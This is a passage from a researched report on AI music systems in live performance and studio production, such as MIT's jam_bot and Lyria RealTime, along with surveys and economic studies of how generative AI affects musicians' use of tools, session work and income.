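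The team also needed suitable training material, so Rudess improvised recordings structured to teach the models the style each piece required. Taylor (2024) reports in *A model of virtuosity*, MIT's own account of the project, that Rudess recorded variations on separate elements, from bass lines to chords to melodies, in a New York studio. They resembled the ear-training exercises that Rudess gives students. This took considerable musical work and was closer to composing than to handing over a back catalogue, because Rudess decided in advance what kinds of musical response the software would be able to give.

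The other problem was speed. To run the models on limited hardware, the team stored their weights with fewer bits, a technique called quantisation. The program splits its work into threads that run at the same time, so that taking in Rudess's notes, prompting the model and scheduling the generated notes don't delay one another. The model generates ahead of the music, so a screen could show Rudess what was coming. If it was unwelcome, Rudess could restart the generation or use a kill switch to take back control. Blanchard told Taylor that Suno and Udio are interesting but lack this kind of control.

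Naseck built a second preview for the audience, a grid of petal-shaped panels behind Rudess that moved according to what the model was playing and about to play. Jazz musicians nod and make eye contact before a change, and an audience picks up these signals, which are missing when the music comes from a laptop.

In a duet inspired by Bach, Rudess played a few measures and let the software continue, then told the audience that it was "a combination of a whole lot of fun and really, really challenging". He had wanted the jam_bot to "feel like a version of myself", and said afterwards that working with it gave an "analytical look at how I actually think and play". Blanchard and colleagues write that the concert met with critical acclaim, but Rudess is a co-author of their paper. The concert does show that a language model can keep up with a virtuoso in public, in styles that the virtuoso has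 prepared it for. The preparation took about a year and a university laboratory, and few working keyboard players could arrange either.

The later work is franker about what was missing. Blanchard, Naseck and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Expressive Musical Conversation in the jam_bot*, write that the original ways of interacting constrained the tempo, the form or the musical roles. They made four changes:

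- The model now includes velocity, the MIDI measure of how hard a player strikes a key. The earlier version did not model it, so Rudess could not make the jam_bot play softly by playing softly.
- Velocity makes the sequences longer. If a format uses three tokens per note, as MIDI-LLM does, a fourth for velocity means a third more tokens in the same time. The team rewrote the software that runs the model to make it faster.
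- A new kind of training supports free call and response at varying tempos.
- The program compensates for the delay between sending a MIDI note to an outside instrument and hearing it, much as Aria-Duet does for piano hammers.

The team measured the new software's speed and the effect of the timing correction, and published MIDI samples. The measurements show that the engineering works, but not whether Rudess or anyone else finds the new version better to play with. The MIDI Association's *Jordan Rudess Brings MIT's JAM_BOT to Life* reports on a 2026 performance, but it is too promotional to settle that question.

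### Jazz musicians with three different systems

Musicians who hadn't spent a year with the jam_bot have also performed with it in concert. In *Agents in Concert*, Brade, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with local jazz musicians for two months, from first experiments through rehearsals to a public concert for 97 people. The musicians improvised three pieces with software based on the jam_bot, Somax2 (a later relative of OMax) and VampNet, which generates variations on short loops of audio. The team chose and adapted the systems to suit each performer's strengths.

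Much of the two months went into making the software playable. For a musician who works with loops, the team connected a generative system to a guitar pedal, which left both hands free to play. They also displayed the model's predictions so that players could see what was coming. The system in *ReaLJam* (2025) similarly shows its planned notes in a falling display while a musician improvises. Musicians in that study enjoyed jamming with it, and its developers concluded that players should also be able to set the genre or ask for sparser playing.

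These previews warn the players of what is coming, but the software still receives none of their nods or glances.

The jazz musicians, who were responsible for the piece, tended to rein in the software's wilder output. Some people in the audience had expected it to have as much freedom as possible, presumably because they had come to hear what a machine would do. Afterwards the musicians said that with more practice they might have given the software more freedom, and they advised future performers to embrace the uncertainty.

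For a working band this is a real cost. Two months of development went into three pieces, and the players still felt under-rehearsed.

### A saxophonist, a guitarist and a cellist play through a delay

*Live Music Diffusion Models* (Novack, Brade et al., 2026) took a less demanding approach and used the delay as an effect. Guitarists have long used delay pedals, which repeat a phrase a moment later. This system also plays the phrase back after a delay, but transforms it first.

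The software collects a block of the musician's sound and reduces it to a sketch, which consists of the strongest pitches at each moment and a curve of the loudness. A diffusion model then generates a new block that follows the sketch in a different sound. If a block lasts *S* seconds and the computer needs *τ* seconds to generate the next one, the delay is

Δ = *S* + *τ*, with *τ* < *S*

The condition prevents gaps and keeps the delay below twice the block length. The team's main model, trained on a public collection of recorded music, used blocks of just under half a second and had a total delay of just under one second on a gaming laptop. A second model, trained on everyday sounds such as wind chimes, had a delay of about three seconds.

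A one-second delay lasts two beats at 120 beats per minute, so the model's answers would land on the beat, but at 100 beats per minute it lasts 1.67 beats and they would land between beats. Players of ordinary delay pedals set the pedal to suit the song, but here the computer imposes a minimum delay. To improve the rhythm, the team also tried giving the model a mix of the musician and a drum loop.

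In trials reported in May 2026, the team worked with three players from a fellowship programme at its institution. A saxophonist and a guitarist tried both models in sessions of about an hour that included short jams and an interview. A cellist worked with the team on a composed piece for a model trained on recordings of humpback whales and performed it at a public concert.

Each player learned something about steering the model. The saxophonist found that it imitated high notes with a bright, synthesizer-like sound and turned notes below a certain range into deep bass tones. In another improvisation, the saxophonist played extended techniques against the sound of wind chimes. The guitarist said that the main model "both follows you and accurately throws out new ideas", and that it still added something when the guitar part hardly changed.

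The cellist's account is the most detailed. The whale model tended to return one of two types of call, at a pitch close to the cello's but rarely the same. The cellist called this "constrained unpredictability". Over time the cellist learned to shape the calls by varying the loudness and the rise and fall of the cello line, and at one point built towards a climax and heard the calls follow. The cellist found it hard to decide when to start an exchange, when to answer, and when to carry on regardless and trust that something would come of it.

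These are the skills of an improviser in a duo, and the cellist had to learn them for this particular model.

The model only loosely followed the melody, loudness and rhythm it was given. In tests on 200 excerpts from recorded stems, Novack and colleagues compared the short-block version with a model that processed each excerpt as a whole. The short-block version scored 0.21 against 0.33 for melody, 0.38 against 0.57 for loudness, and 0.42 against 0.48 for rhythm. Loose following was enough for the cellist, but it would disappoint a player who wanted a doubled melody.

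Text control failed more clearly. During live playing, the main model soon drifted back to generic electronic dance music whatever the prompt, including "disco" and "rock and roll". The team suspects that converting the model to run on a laptop caused this, because it did not happen in their other tests. Electronic dance music is also over-represented in the training recordings, and the team found that country and jazz prompts worked less well. The everyday-sounds model, by contrast, followed text but responded poorly to pitch, probably because many of its training sounds have no clear pitch.

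A study of three players can show what a system is like to play and which habits it rewards, but not how many musicians would want it, especially when the interviewers built the system.

### Steering by text and knobs

The musicians in the trials above steered the models mainly by playing. Chaz Bear, who records as Toro y Moi, instead used a physical MIDI controller to steer Lyria RealTime in a set before the keynote at Google's I/O conference in 2025. Lyria RealTime is a live model that Google hosts, and it works in blocks, like the first Magenta RealTime. Google DeepMind's *Lyria RealTime API* explains that the controller's knobs can set how strongly each of several text descriptions influences a continuous stream of music. The model also accepts direct settings for tempo, key, brightness and note density, and can silence the drums or bass.

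A change takes up to two seconds to become audible, which is a full bar of 4/4 at 120 beats per minute. The performance is therefore more like a DJ set, in which the performer thinks a few bars ahead, than like playing an instrument. Bear still made musical decisions throughout, about what to blend and how long to stay with it. Google DeepMind describes the result as full of surprises for performer and audience, but it has an interest in praising its own product at its own event. It gives neither Bear's opinion nor the terms of the booking.

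For the studio study *AI-Assisted Music Production*, researchers in Milan asked 17 music producers from seven countries to make a piece of music in a one-hour session. The producers used their own laptops and software, plus a web page that generated music from text prompts with MusicGen and split the result into drums, bass, guitar, piano and everything else. They could prompt again as often as they liked. The researchers recorded the screen and sound, gave questionnaires before and after, and interviewed each producer at the end.

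Most of the producers, 13 of the 17, had used AI music tools before. Their experience ran from under a year to more than five years, although the published percentages on this point fit 19 people and not 17, so there may be a slip in the tally. Their answers after the session were more consistent:

| Question | Answer | Producers (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Where would you use the tool? | Finding ideas | 16 |
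| | Variations and experiments | 8 |
| | Composing and arranging | 6 |
| | Remixing existing tracks | 4 |
| What is AI-generated music suited to? | Background music for games, YouTube and other media | 15 |
| | Help with music production | 15 |
| | Experimental production and sound design | 11 |
| | Film, television or advertising soundtracks | 8 |
| | Listening for its own sake | 3 |

In the first half of the table, the producers describe the tool as a sketchpad that leaves their own work intact. In the second half, nearly all of them name background music as a good use for its output. Composers of production music sell background music, and so do some producers. The producers were giving opinions about the tool and weren't asked about income, but their answers suggest that musicians can welcome a tool in their own work and still expect it to take away work elsewhere.

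Musicians lacked the control they needed to fit generated sound with other material. The tempo was often wrong. One producer could not slice the clips into loops or match them to another track, and was not sure the key was right. A prompt for a solo jazz marimba also produced other instruments. The tool for separating instruments then added noise, and for one producer it missed clearly audible guitar and piano. Nobody could edit a clip directly. One producer asked for a second prompt that would change only part of a clip, and another wanted to move the notes by hand.

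Several producers responded by changing the piece. One moved the generated clips from the main material to the background. Another stretched the badly timed ones in GarageBand and found "a very new direction of experimental music". A third said that the tool had redefined the project, "inspiring new ways to create rather than helping me achieve my original idea". The researchers ask whether this widens producers' creativity or pushes it somewhere they did not intend to go. The answer depends a good deal on whether producers are working for themselves, since a producer whose client has asked for 96 beats per minute in A cannot follow an accident.

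The failures were partly due to the study's design. MusicGen dates from 2023, and the researchers left its melody input switched off to concentrate on text. Humming or playing a phrase would have given producers more influence over the pitch. Newer tools accept tempo and key directly, and some can edit single sections, so they now meet several of the producers' requests. The study also had no session without the tool and no independent listeners to judge the tracks. It shows where producers got stuck, but the only evidence that the loops inspired them is their own reports.

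However, these 17 people are probably the least biased sources in this section. The team recruited them through producers' communities and mailing lists, and they did not help build what they tested.

### Two orchestral players and a generated violin part

In the cases so far, the musician played and the software added parts around what they played. In *Co-Composition with an Anticipatory Music Transformer*, Thickstun, Reiley and Liang (2024) instead used a model to compose a violin accompaniment to Beethoven's *Für Elise*, and two San Francisco Symphony players, the violinist In Sun Jang and the pianist John Wilson, performed the result.

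The model uses anticipation, the method MIDI-LLM uses to fill gaps in lead sheets. Here the fixed notes were Beethoven's. Because the model outputs notes, the violinist supplied what notation leaves out, such as bowing, tone, and the small delays that a pianist responds to.

This divides the work differently from the jam_bot. The software did the arranger's job, and the violinist gained a part in a piece written for solo piano. The project was a demonstration and probably displaced nobody, but if an orchestra's education department used the method, it might create some work for players and take some away from arrangers.

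### Who else was on stage, and who was paid

Rudess shared the stage at the September 2024 concert with Camilla Bäckman, a violinist and singer who had performed with him before. The jam_bot mainly played keyboard roles, so it might have replaced a second keyboardist, but nothing suggests that Rudess would have hired one. The project also gave work to a mechanical designer, a fabricator and a visiting student, whom Taylor names as helping Naseck with the moving panels. No account of the concert gives anyone's fee.

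At the end, Rudess and Bäckman walked off and let the software continue alone, with the panels moving to its chords. Naseck recalls that the audience was on the edge of its seats. This was the only moment in any of these performances when the software played with no musician on stage, and if Naseck is right, it worked partly because the two musicians had just walked off.

In their competition entry *The JAM_BOT*, Naseck and Blanchard say they want to fill the "negative space" in live music, meaning things that people don't currently do. Their example is a soloist improvising with a simulated symphony orchestra that responds to every gesture, which they call hardly possible with many human players. The argument is fair up to a point, because software that does what nobody was hired to do takes no one's job. But the American conductor Butch Morris spent decades leading groups of improvisers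 with hand signals, so people have already done some of this. A simulated orchestra that can improvise with a soloist could also play the string parts on a tour that would otherwise have hired a string section.

The project's clearest sign that such a system could displace musicians came when Joseph Paradiso, who heads the research group, played a chord sequence and had Rudess's model improvise the lead over it. Paradiso compared it to having a musical "bee" of Rudess buzzing around the chords, and he expects plugins of people's favourite musicians to follow. He was delighted, and no session player lost work that day. As a product, though, the model would give anyone a solo in Rudess's style without hiring him or a less famous keyboardist who can play that way. The same model can augment Rudess's playing on stage and compete with session musicians in a studio. Naseck and Blanchard have filed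 a provisional patent and have no direct plans to sell the system, though they mention possible plugins for composition and for practising improvisation.

Rudess has met resistance from fellow musicians and told Taylor he sympathizes with those who feel threatened. Researchers discussed economic consequences for only 10 of the 184 systems that Kim and colleagues examined. For seven of those, they raised the danger that audiences would value human musicianship less, and for five, including the jam_bot, they raised the replacement of performers.

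The field is also small. Stephen Brade and Anna Huang both co-wrote the survey, the 2025 jam_bot paper, the jazz concert study and the delay-effect trials, and Huang developed the type of network Blanchard used to build the jam_bot. This isn't improper, since instrument builders have always worked with players they know, but nearly all the accounts from performers come from musicians whom the developers chose, taught and interviewed. Rudess also co-wrote a paper with them.

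None of these projects compared the software with a human accompanist, which is the comparison a bandleader with a limited budget would make. Such a test would not be hard to arrange for the jazz concert. The same musicians could prepare each piece twice, once with the software and once with a hired player, with equal rehearsal time and money. They could then perform both versions for listeners who didn't know which was which, and say which partner they would book again. The software's cost would have to include its engineers' time. At two months for three pieces, the hired player would be much cheaper, though that would change if the same set-up served a hundred bands.

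## What musicians report about use and income

The trials in the last section involved a few dozen musicians at most, and developers had picked many of the performers. Surveys reach thousands of musicians, but their results also depend heavily on who chooses the respondents. LANDR's *How Musicians Really Use AI* (2025) reports that 87% of artists use AI, while Tracklib's *Music Producers & AI 2025* (2025) reports 32% for producers. The two companies ran their surveys within a few weeks of each other.

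### Who asked, and whom

Most of these surveys come from organisations with a stake in the answers. LANDR sells automatic mastering, the final adjustment of a track's loudness and tone before release. Moises, whose app splits songs into stems so that people can practise along, paid for the research in Water & Music's *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026). Muse Group surveyed users of its own products, the guitar site Ultimate Guitar, the notation program MuseScore and the audio editor Audacity, for *Real musicians on AI in music* (2026). Sonarworks, which recently launched a virtual vocalist, commissioned the Sound On Sound magazine survey that Inglis summarises in *AI & Music Tech In 2026*.

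Tracklib has the opposite commercial interest, because it licenses human-made recordings for producers to sample. It titled its announcement of the results *Global study reveals music producers are rejecting AI* (2025), although 45% of respondents were neutral and 38% were against.

Collecting societies have also surveyed their members. They want AI companies to ask permission and pay for the music they train on, and evidence that their members are worried supports that case. Goldmedia's *AI and Music* (2024) covers members of APRA AMCOS in Australia and New Zealand, Teosto's *AI in the music industry 2025* (2025) covers Finland, and SGAE's *Estudio sobre el impacto económico y social de la IA* (2025) covers Spain. In Britain, PRS for Music and the Independent Society of Musicians (ISM), a professional body, both published surveys in January 2026. According to Complete Music Update's *UK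 government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (2026), they hoped to influence ministers who were about to set out their plans on copyright. The Independent reports that the ISM worked with organisations for authors, actors, illustrators and photographers.

*Musicians at work in the platform and AI era* (de Rijk and Prey, 2026) reports the one large academic survey, which questioned 1,198 musicians in Brazil, Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria and South Korea. The European Research Council funded the survey, and de Rijk and Prey conducted it with the polling firm Ipsos. They recruited musicians through social media adverts and local networks, so even this sample includes only people who saw an invitation and chose to answer.

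Eight of the surveys give a figure for AI use:

| Survey | Whom it reached | Replies | When | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANDR | Its own community | 1,241 | Autumn 2025 | AI anywhere in the workflow, promotion included | 87% |
| Muse Group | Users of its products | 1,200 | Published March 2026 | An AI feature in a music tool, past 3 months | 70% |
| Sound On Sound with Sonarworks | Music creators, mostly experienced professionals | Almost 1,200 | Published February 2026 | Regular use, or occasional and experimental use | About 20% regular, about 50% occasional |
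| Water & Music for Moises | About 80% Moises users and followers | 1,525 | November–December 2025 | AI for music-related work, past 12 months | 67% |
| Goldmedia for APRA AMCOS | Society members | 4,274 | May–June 2024 | Ever used AI in music or other creative work | 38% |
| Teosto | Members, partner organisations, social media | 1,108 | December 2024–January 2025 | Ever used AI to create music | 35% |
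| SGAE | Society members, by email | 1,257 | December 2024–January 2025 | Ever used AI tools in work with music | 34% |
| Tracklib | Its social media followers | 1,734 | October 2025 | Currently uses AI in music production | 32% |

### Why the figures for use differ so much

In half of the surveys, two thirds or more of respondents reported using AI, and in the other half 32% to 38% did. Muse Group's figure is about twice as high as the societies', even though Muse Group asked only about the past three months and the societies asked whether members had ever used AI. That difference in wording should have narrowed the gap.

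Recruitment probably explains much of this. Musicians join a collecting society because they have written music that might earn royalties, whatever software they use. People on Moises' mailing list have already shown an interest in an AI tool. Yet a third of the Moises sample answered "no" or "unsure" when asked whether they had used AI for music. Some may follow the company without using the app, and others may not think of splitting a song into stems as AI. When Muse Group asked respondents what "AI features" meant to them, 40% thought of generating new content and 32% of help with technical tasks.

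Some of the gap also comes from timing. The society surveys are about a year older than the others, and 69% of LANDR's respondents said they were using more AI tools than a year earlier. But Tracklib's survey is as recent as LANDR's, and its result is close to those of the society surveys.

The gap of 55 percentage points between LANDR's and Tracklib's figures therefore comes from wording and recruitment. LANDR asked about 52 possible uses, including cover art and audience research, while Tracklib asked about music production. In Teosto's survey, 35% of respondents had used AI to create music and 47% had used it for anything musical, which suggests that a broader definition adds roughly 12 points. Even if LANDR's list added twice as much, more than half of the gap would remain, most likely because the two companies reached different people.

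Large samples don't solve this problem. SGAE gives a margin of error of 2.8 points, which comes from the standard formula for a random sample of *n* people:

margin = 2 × √(0.25 / *n*)

With 1,257 replies this is 0.028, as stated. The formula covers only chance variation in the sample, and assumes that every member was equally likely to answer. If members who had used AI were twice as likely to open an email about it, the 34% in the replies would correspond to about 20% of the membership, an error five times as large as the stated margin. If members who dislike AI were more likely to reply, 34% would be too low. The APRA AMCOS sample is the largest in the table, but it covers about 3.6% of the society's 119,000 members.

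The society figures are probably the better guide to songwriters and composers as a group in 2024, though current use is likely to be higher. They agree with Goldmedia's earlier *AI and Music*, which surveyed over 15,000 members of the German and French societies GEMA and SACEM in late 2023 and found that about a third had used AI, according to Teosto's comparison. The surveys in the table cover session players who don't write music only if they use one of the companies' products.

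### Professionals and hobbyists

In the Moises survey, 78% of professionals and 60% of hobbyists had used AI in the past year. Of the professionals, 21% paid $50 or more a month for AI music tools, compared with 11% of the hobbyists. Water & Music concludes that professionals are leading adoption.

Its definition of a professional includes anyone who earns some money from music and doesn't call themselves a hobbyist, so a singer who made $300 from weddings last year could be in the same group as a full-time film composer. Muse Group found a similar pattern by skill, with 56% of beginners and 76% of professionals reporting recent use. Both samples consist largely of people who already use the sponsor's software, and professionals may be more likely to have signed up for it for work.

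In other surveys, people who depend on music for their income seem less keen on AI. Over 70% of the Sound On Sound respondents are working professionals with more than ten years' experience, and only about one in five of all respondents uses AI regularly. Their experience shows only that they know the work, though Inglis treats it as a reason to be confident that the results are representative. Among Teosto's respondents who did not use AI, 80% of those who live mainly from music said they would rather not or definitely would not use it in future, compared with 74% of those for whom music is a side income.

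Among users of the sponsors' products, professionals use AI more than amateurs do. It is still unclear whether this is true of all working musicians.

### Help with chores, and resistance to generated music

The survey results are much more consistent on which tasks musicians are willing to hand over to AI. Muse Group asked whether AI was acceptable for each of 11 tasks. The table compares some of the answers with the share of AI users in the Moises survey who had used AI for roughly similar tasks.

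| Task | Acceptable, Muse Group | Used by AI users, Water & Music |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up audio | 70% | – |
| Stem separation | – | 71% |
| Help with practice | 68% | 44% |
| Transcribing audio into notes | 58% | 20% |
| Mixing or mastering | 55% | 32% |
| Suggesting chords or melodies | 54% and 50% | 28% |
| Generating drum patterns, or an accompaniment | 50% | 40% |
| Writing lyrics | 37% | 22% |
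| Finishing or generating a whole song | 32% | 24% |

Musicians are less accepting of AI when it takes over more of what a listener would recognise as the song. Other samples show the same pattern. Tracklib found that 57% of producers favour assistive AI, such as stem splitting and mastering, while 82% oppose generating full songs from text. In Finland, 70% of respondents thought AI could support the creative process by automating manual work, and 45% thought it could help with creative work in general. Almost three fifths of the Sound On Sound respondents saw a use for AI in tedious jobs such as vocal tuning and drum editing, and just under a third saw it as a source of inspiration. This agreement is good evidence because it holds for customers of companies with opposite interests and for members of a society that campaigns against unlicensed training.

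The ranking of individual tasks is less reliable. Stem separation came first in a survey that Moises paid for. In a survey of people who use Audacity and its sister products, noise removal came first at 54% and stem separation came fourth at 38%. Tracklib also found stem separation to be the most common use, but its followers are people who sample old records.

The 40% figure for accompaniment may combine different uses. The survey option was "accompaniment / backing track generation", which covers both a guitarist who removes the guitar from a famous song to play along and one who asks software for a new bass part, as in the 12-bar blues discussed earlier. Much of this use may be practice, since "learned more songs" was the most common benefit in the same survey (40% of AI users). Few of Muse Group's respondents seem to want software that accompanies them live. When they chose the features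 they wanted, 16% picked an accompaniment that follows their tempo, compared with 40% for noise removal.

Musicians express more resistance to full-song generators than some of them show in practice. Tracklib's full report found that 6% of producers who use AI create songs from prompts, or about 2% of all respondents. Its press release gives the 6% as a share of all producers. In Teosto's survey, 6% of all respondents had used AI to create a complete song. In the Moises survey, 24% of AI users had generated a full song from text, or about 16% of all respondents. LANDR reports 29%, mostly for parts such as vocals and instruments. SGAE found that 42% of the AI users in its survey had tried Suno, or about 14% of all respondents.

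Musicians have not become more positive about AI as they have become more familiar with it. *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (Moore, 2026) reports on a survey answered by more than 2,630 members of PRS for Music. Over 70% said they understood how AI makes music, up 19 points from 2023, and 79% were worried about competition from AI-generated music, up five points. In Finland, the share of musicians with a positive attitude to AI fell from 43% to 28% in two years. The youngest musicians are the most negative in two of the surveys. Among Muse Group's respondents aged 18 to 24, 46% had recently used AI features, compared with 70% overall, and 28% opposed them. Finnish respondents under 35 said they knew the most about AI in music, and 75% of them were against it.

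Water & Music asked AI users to list their concerns about AI, and 55% named copyright, while 21% of non-users named it when asked what kept them from using AI. Water & Music concludes from gaps like this one that users worry more, and suggests that this is because they have had to face these questions. The difference in what the two groups were asked is a simpler explanation, since someone can worry a great deal about copyright and stay away from AI because it doesn't interest them.

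### What they say about their income

The most encouraging figures on income come from the Moises survey. Of 983 people who earn money from music, 26% said AI had increased their income over the past 12 months, under 4% said AI had decreased it, 56% reported no change, and the rest were unsure. On Moises' website, Water & Music says the upside outweighs the downside "6-to-1".

Most of the other surveys are much gloomier, but they asked about different things:

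| Asked by | Question, in short | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water & Music | How has AI, as an industry-wide trend, affected your music income in the past year? | 983 who earn from music | 26% up, under 4% down, 56% unchanged |
| SGAE | What effect does AI have on your work now? | 428 AI users | 23% lower costs, 4% more income |
| SGAE | Will AI affect your music income? | 1,257 members | 13% for the better, 26% for the worse, 30% neither, 31% don't know |
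| Teosto | How does AI affect your income now? | 1,069 | More than three quarters: it reduces it |
| Muse Group | Will AI tools make it harder for musicians to earn money? | 1,200 users | 64% agree |
| Goldmedia | Are you concerned that creators could no longer live from their work? | 4,201 members | 82% are |
| PRS for Music | Could AI harm creators' livelihoods? | Over 2,630 members | 76% agree |
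| ISM | Does unregulated generative AI threaten your ability to earn a living? | Musicians | 73% say yes |

Only the first, second and fourth questions are about the present. The rest measure expectations, and most members of a collecting society would probably say that AI could harm someone's livelihood.

Moises asked people to answer its question "whether or not you personally use AI", so the results don't measure what their own tools earned them, although Moises' summary suggests they do. SGAE came closer by asking its 428 AI users what AI was doing for their work. More than a third said they could create and produce more, and 23% mentioned savings, but only 4% mentioned more income. Even among the 99 who often used AI for composing, only 10% mentioned more income.

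Teosto's result is hard to take at face value. Its chart shows only answers that AI raises or lowers income, "a lot" or "to some extent", with no option for "no change". A songwriter whose earnings had stayed the same would have had to choose a side or skip the question. Of the respondents, 1,069 answered it, but only 779 described making music as a main or extra source of income. Some of the others may earn a living at labels or publishers, but many were probably expressing a general feeling rather than reporting an effect on their own income.

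### Counting people instead of money

All these percentages are shares of musicians, whose incomes are very unequal. In de Rijk and Prey's survey, 26% had earned nothing from music in the previous year, another 29% had earned less than €1,000, and 8% had earned more than €30,000. The musicians in the Moises sample are mostly North American and probably earn more, but they must also include many for whom an increase in income means one extra paid gig.

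If 26 out of 100 musicians gained €200 each and four lost €5,000 each, the survey result would be the same as Moises', even though the group as a whole would be €14,800 poorer. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the surveys would look the same if it had.

In SGAE's breakdown by earnings, 47% of the 153 members who had earned more than €7,000 in royalties in at least one year expected AI to reduce their income, and 8% expected it to help. Across all earnings levels, a third of the members who expected a loss thought they would lose more than half their music income within three years, while the largest group of those who expected a gain thought it would be 10% or less. These are forecasts by people with reason to be anxious, but the higher earners also have the most royalties to lose.

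AI users are more hopeful than non-users about how AI will affect their income. In the same survey, 25% of users expected AI to raise their income and 22% expected it to lower it, compared with 7% and 28% of non-users. Using AI may have shown some users a way to earn more. It is just as possible that optimists are quicker to try new software, or that musicians whose careers are going well have more money for subscriptions. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to question the same musicians before and after they started using AI, and compare them with similar musicians who never did.

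In Muse Group's survey, 68% of respondents agreed that AI tools would mostly help musicians be more productive, and 64% agreed that the tools would make it harder for musicians to earn money. At least 31% therefore agreed with both statements.

### The saving and the lost fee

In the Moises survey, 19.7% of the 1,021 AI users, or about 200 people, said that AI had helped them reduce "costs on studio time or session musicians". Each of those savings may have meant less income for a studio or another musician.

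Some of the savings will not have taken work from players. The answer combines two expenses, and a band that rehearses with separated stems may need fewer hours in the studio, which affects the studio's owner and engineer. Others may have saved money on a bassist and spent it on a violinist. In the same survey, 29% said AI had helped them finish more tracks, and someone who finishes more songs can hire more often even while using AI for some of them, as the example in the first section showed. Water & Music did not ask how many players respondents had hired before and after they started using AI.

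But suppose each of the 200 had dropped two paid sessions in the year, or 400 in total. If a busy session player does 100 a year, that is a year's work for four people. The survey would record 200 savings and, if it reached all four players, four losses. If the lost sessions were instead spread over 200 players, each would have lost two, and few would have noticed, let alone known why.

"Studio or session musician" was the fourth most common role in the sample, but Water & Music doesn't give the income results by role. It also found about four fifths of its respondents through an app that session players with no interest in AI have little reason to install. A player whose regular client switched to generated bass lines might also have left music before the survey.

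LANDR's *The State of AI in Music* quotes one respondent who uses AI "as if it was a band of session musicians". Another, who admits to singing badly, can now make songs without having to get someone else to sing. Both quotations come from people who use AI rather than from the musicians they might otherwise have worked with, and neither shows whether anyone lost paid work. The first respondent may never have been able to afford a band, and the second may have relied on a friend who sang for free.

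Surveys of musicians miss many customers of production music, because those customers aren't musicians. When Berklee, the American music college, asked people how they find music for video, 19% said they used generative AI, 41% used YouTube's free audio library and 46% saved sounds from TikTok and Instagram. A composer whose library tracks sell less than last year could have lost sales to any of these sources or to another composer.

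## Evidence on hiring, commissions and earnings

Surveys record what musicians think has happened to their income. Economists can also count jobs, sales and royalties, but so far they have mostly done so for artists in general or for people who sell images. Very little of this work covers session musicians, whose losses are the easiest to miss.

### A songwriter and a guitarist

Suppose a songwriter pays a guitarist $200 to play on each of ten demos a year, for a total of $2,000. With an accompaniment tool, the songwriter makes 25 demos with generated guitar and picks five songs to release. The guitarist plays on those five for $300 each, earning $1,500. The songwriter now makes 150% more demos, while the guitarist earns 25% less.

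In the bassist example in the first section, only the number of sessions changed. Here the fee changes too, so the guitarist breaks even when

share of songs with a hired guitarist = (old sessions / new songs) × (old fee / new fee) = (10 / 25) × (200 / 300) = 0.27

For the guitarist to earn $2,000 at $300 a session, the songwriter has to hire them for seven of the 25 songs, since six sessions would bring in only $1,800. At the old fee of $200, it would take ten sessions. If the songwriter still wants only five, the fee has to rise to $400.

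The guitarist also has five free days and could more than make up the loss with two more $300 sessions for someone else. But other songwriters may be making the same change. If ten of them do, guitarists lose $5,000 in total, and replacing it would take 17 new clients who each pay for one $300 session. Those clients could exist, because someone who could never afford a demo might now get a song far enough along to want a real guitar on it.

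The $300 sessions may also go to a different player. A songwriter with money for only five recordings may want someone better known, and the guitarist who used to play on the demos would then lose the whole $2,000. Demo work is also one of the ways a less established player gets heard.

### Artists' pay and jobs in American statistics

The most direct study of artists' earnings is *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025), published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. Christos Makridis, an economist at Arizona State University and the polling firm Gallup, combined two sets of US government data for 2017 to 2024. One covers wages and employment in payroll jobs, and the other, the American Community Survey, is a household survey that also includes the self-employed.

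Makridis gave each artistic occupation an exposure score from an index that other researchers published in 2024. It estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that a large language model could plausibly do or help with. In an article for Gallup, *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, he lists some of the scores:

| Occupation | Exposure score |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | About 0.70 |
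| Special effects artists and animators | About 0.54 |
| Disc jockeys, art directors, producers and directors | About 0.50 |
| Craft artists, choreographers | 0.27 to 0.28 |
| Actors | About 0.18 |
| Dancers | About 0.04 |

The study then uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups changed. If composers' pay rose by 6% after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and dancers' pay rose by 4%, the extra two points would be the estimated effect of exposure. In simplified form, the regression for all the occupations together is

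log earnings = occupation effect + year effect + *β* × exposure × (after ChatGPT)

A negative *β* would mean that more exposed occupations fell behind less exposed ones. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have kept pace with each other.

Makridis found no sign that artists in more exposed occupations fell behind on pay. In the payroll data, the estimated link between exposure and pay (*β*) was slightly positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the household survey, these artists earned modestly more in 2023, and the gain partly faded in 2024. The employment results were less clear, and some versions of the analysis showed weaker growth in more exposed occupations in 2023. Hours changed the most, rising from 2022 and staying high through 2024. In *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), an article from his university's W. P. Carey School of Business, Makridis calls the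 results "somewhat positive", notes the high standard errors, and says that the effects may change as adoption grows.

The timing makes the results harder to interpret. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it can hardly explain a rise in hours that began that year. The pandemic also fell in the middle of the period, and it hurt dancers and actors far more than composers. Employment among performers would have recovered faster as stages reopened, which could make composers' job growth look weak for reasons unrelated to AI.

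The index has a more basic problem for session guitarists, because it measures what language models can do. An index of this kind would probably give a guitarist a low score, like a dancer's, because the work is physical. But the songwriter needs only a recording of a guitar part, which an accompaniment tool supplies.

A low score would put guitarists in the group that the study treats as barely affected. If they then lost work to generated guitar, average pay in that group would fall, composers would seem to do well by comparison, and *β* would become more positive. Session players' losses could therefore appear as evidence that AI helps artists.

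Pooling occupations causes a similar problem. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, has its own index, which gives "musicians, singers and composers" a single score of 0.28, according to *Musicians, Singers and Composers* on the third-party site Singulariki. The two indexes use different scales, but a single score can't describe both a jingle composer and an orchestral cellist. Household surveys also usually assign each person one main occupation, so a guitarist who earns most from teaching counts as a teacher, and income lost from demo sessions appears only as a small fall in a teacher's pay.

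Otis College (2026) reports a similar pattern in California, where the creative occupations most exposed to AI gained jobs after 2022 while the creative economy as a whole lost them. The college attributes the overall losses to causes specific to the industries and the state. This is reasonable evidence against a general collapse of creative employment, but it is of little use for judging how any one kind of musician has fared.

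### Session bookings and freelance listings

No published study seems to have tracked musicians' session bookings or freelance-site listings from before full-song generators appeared to afterward. Researchers could use musicians' unions' records of sessions under union agreements, but these usually leave out work such as a $200 demo that a guitarist records at home.

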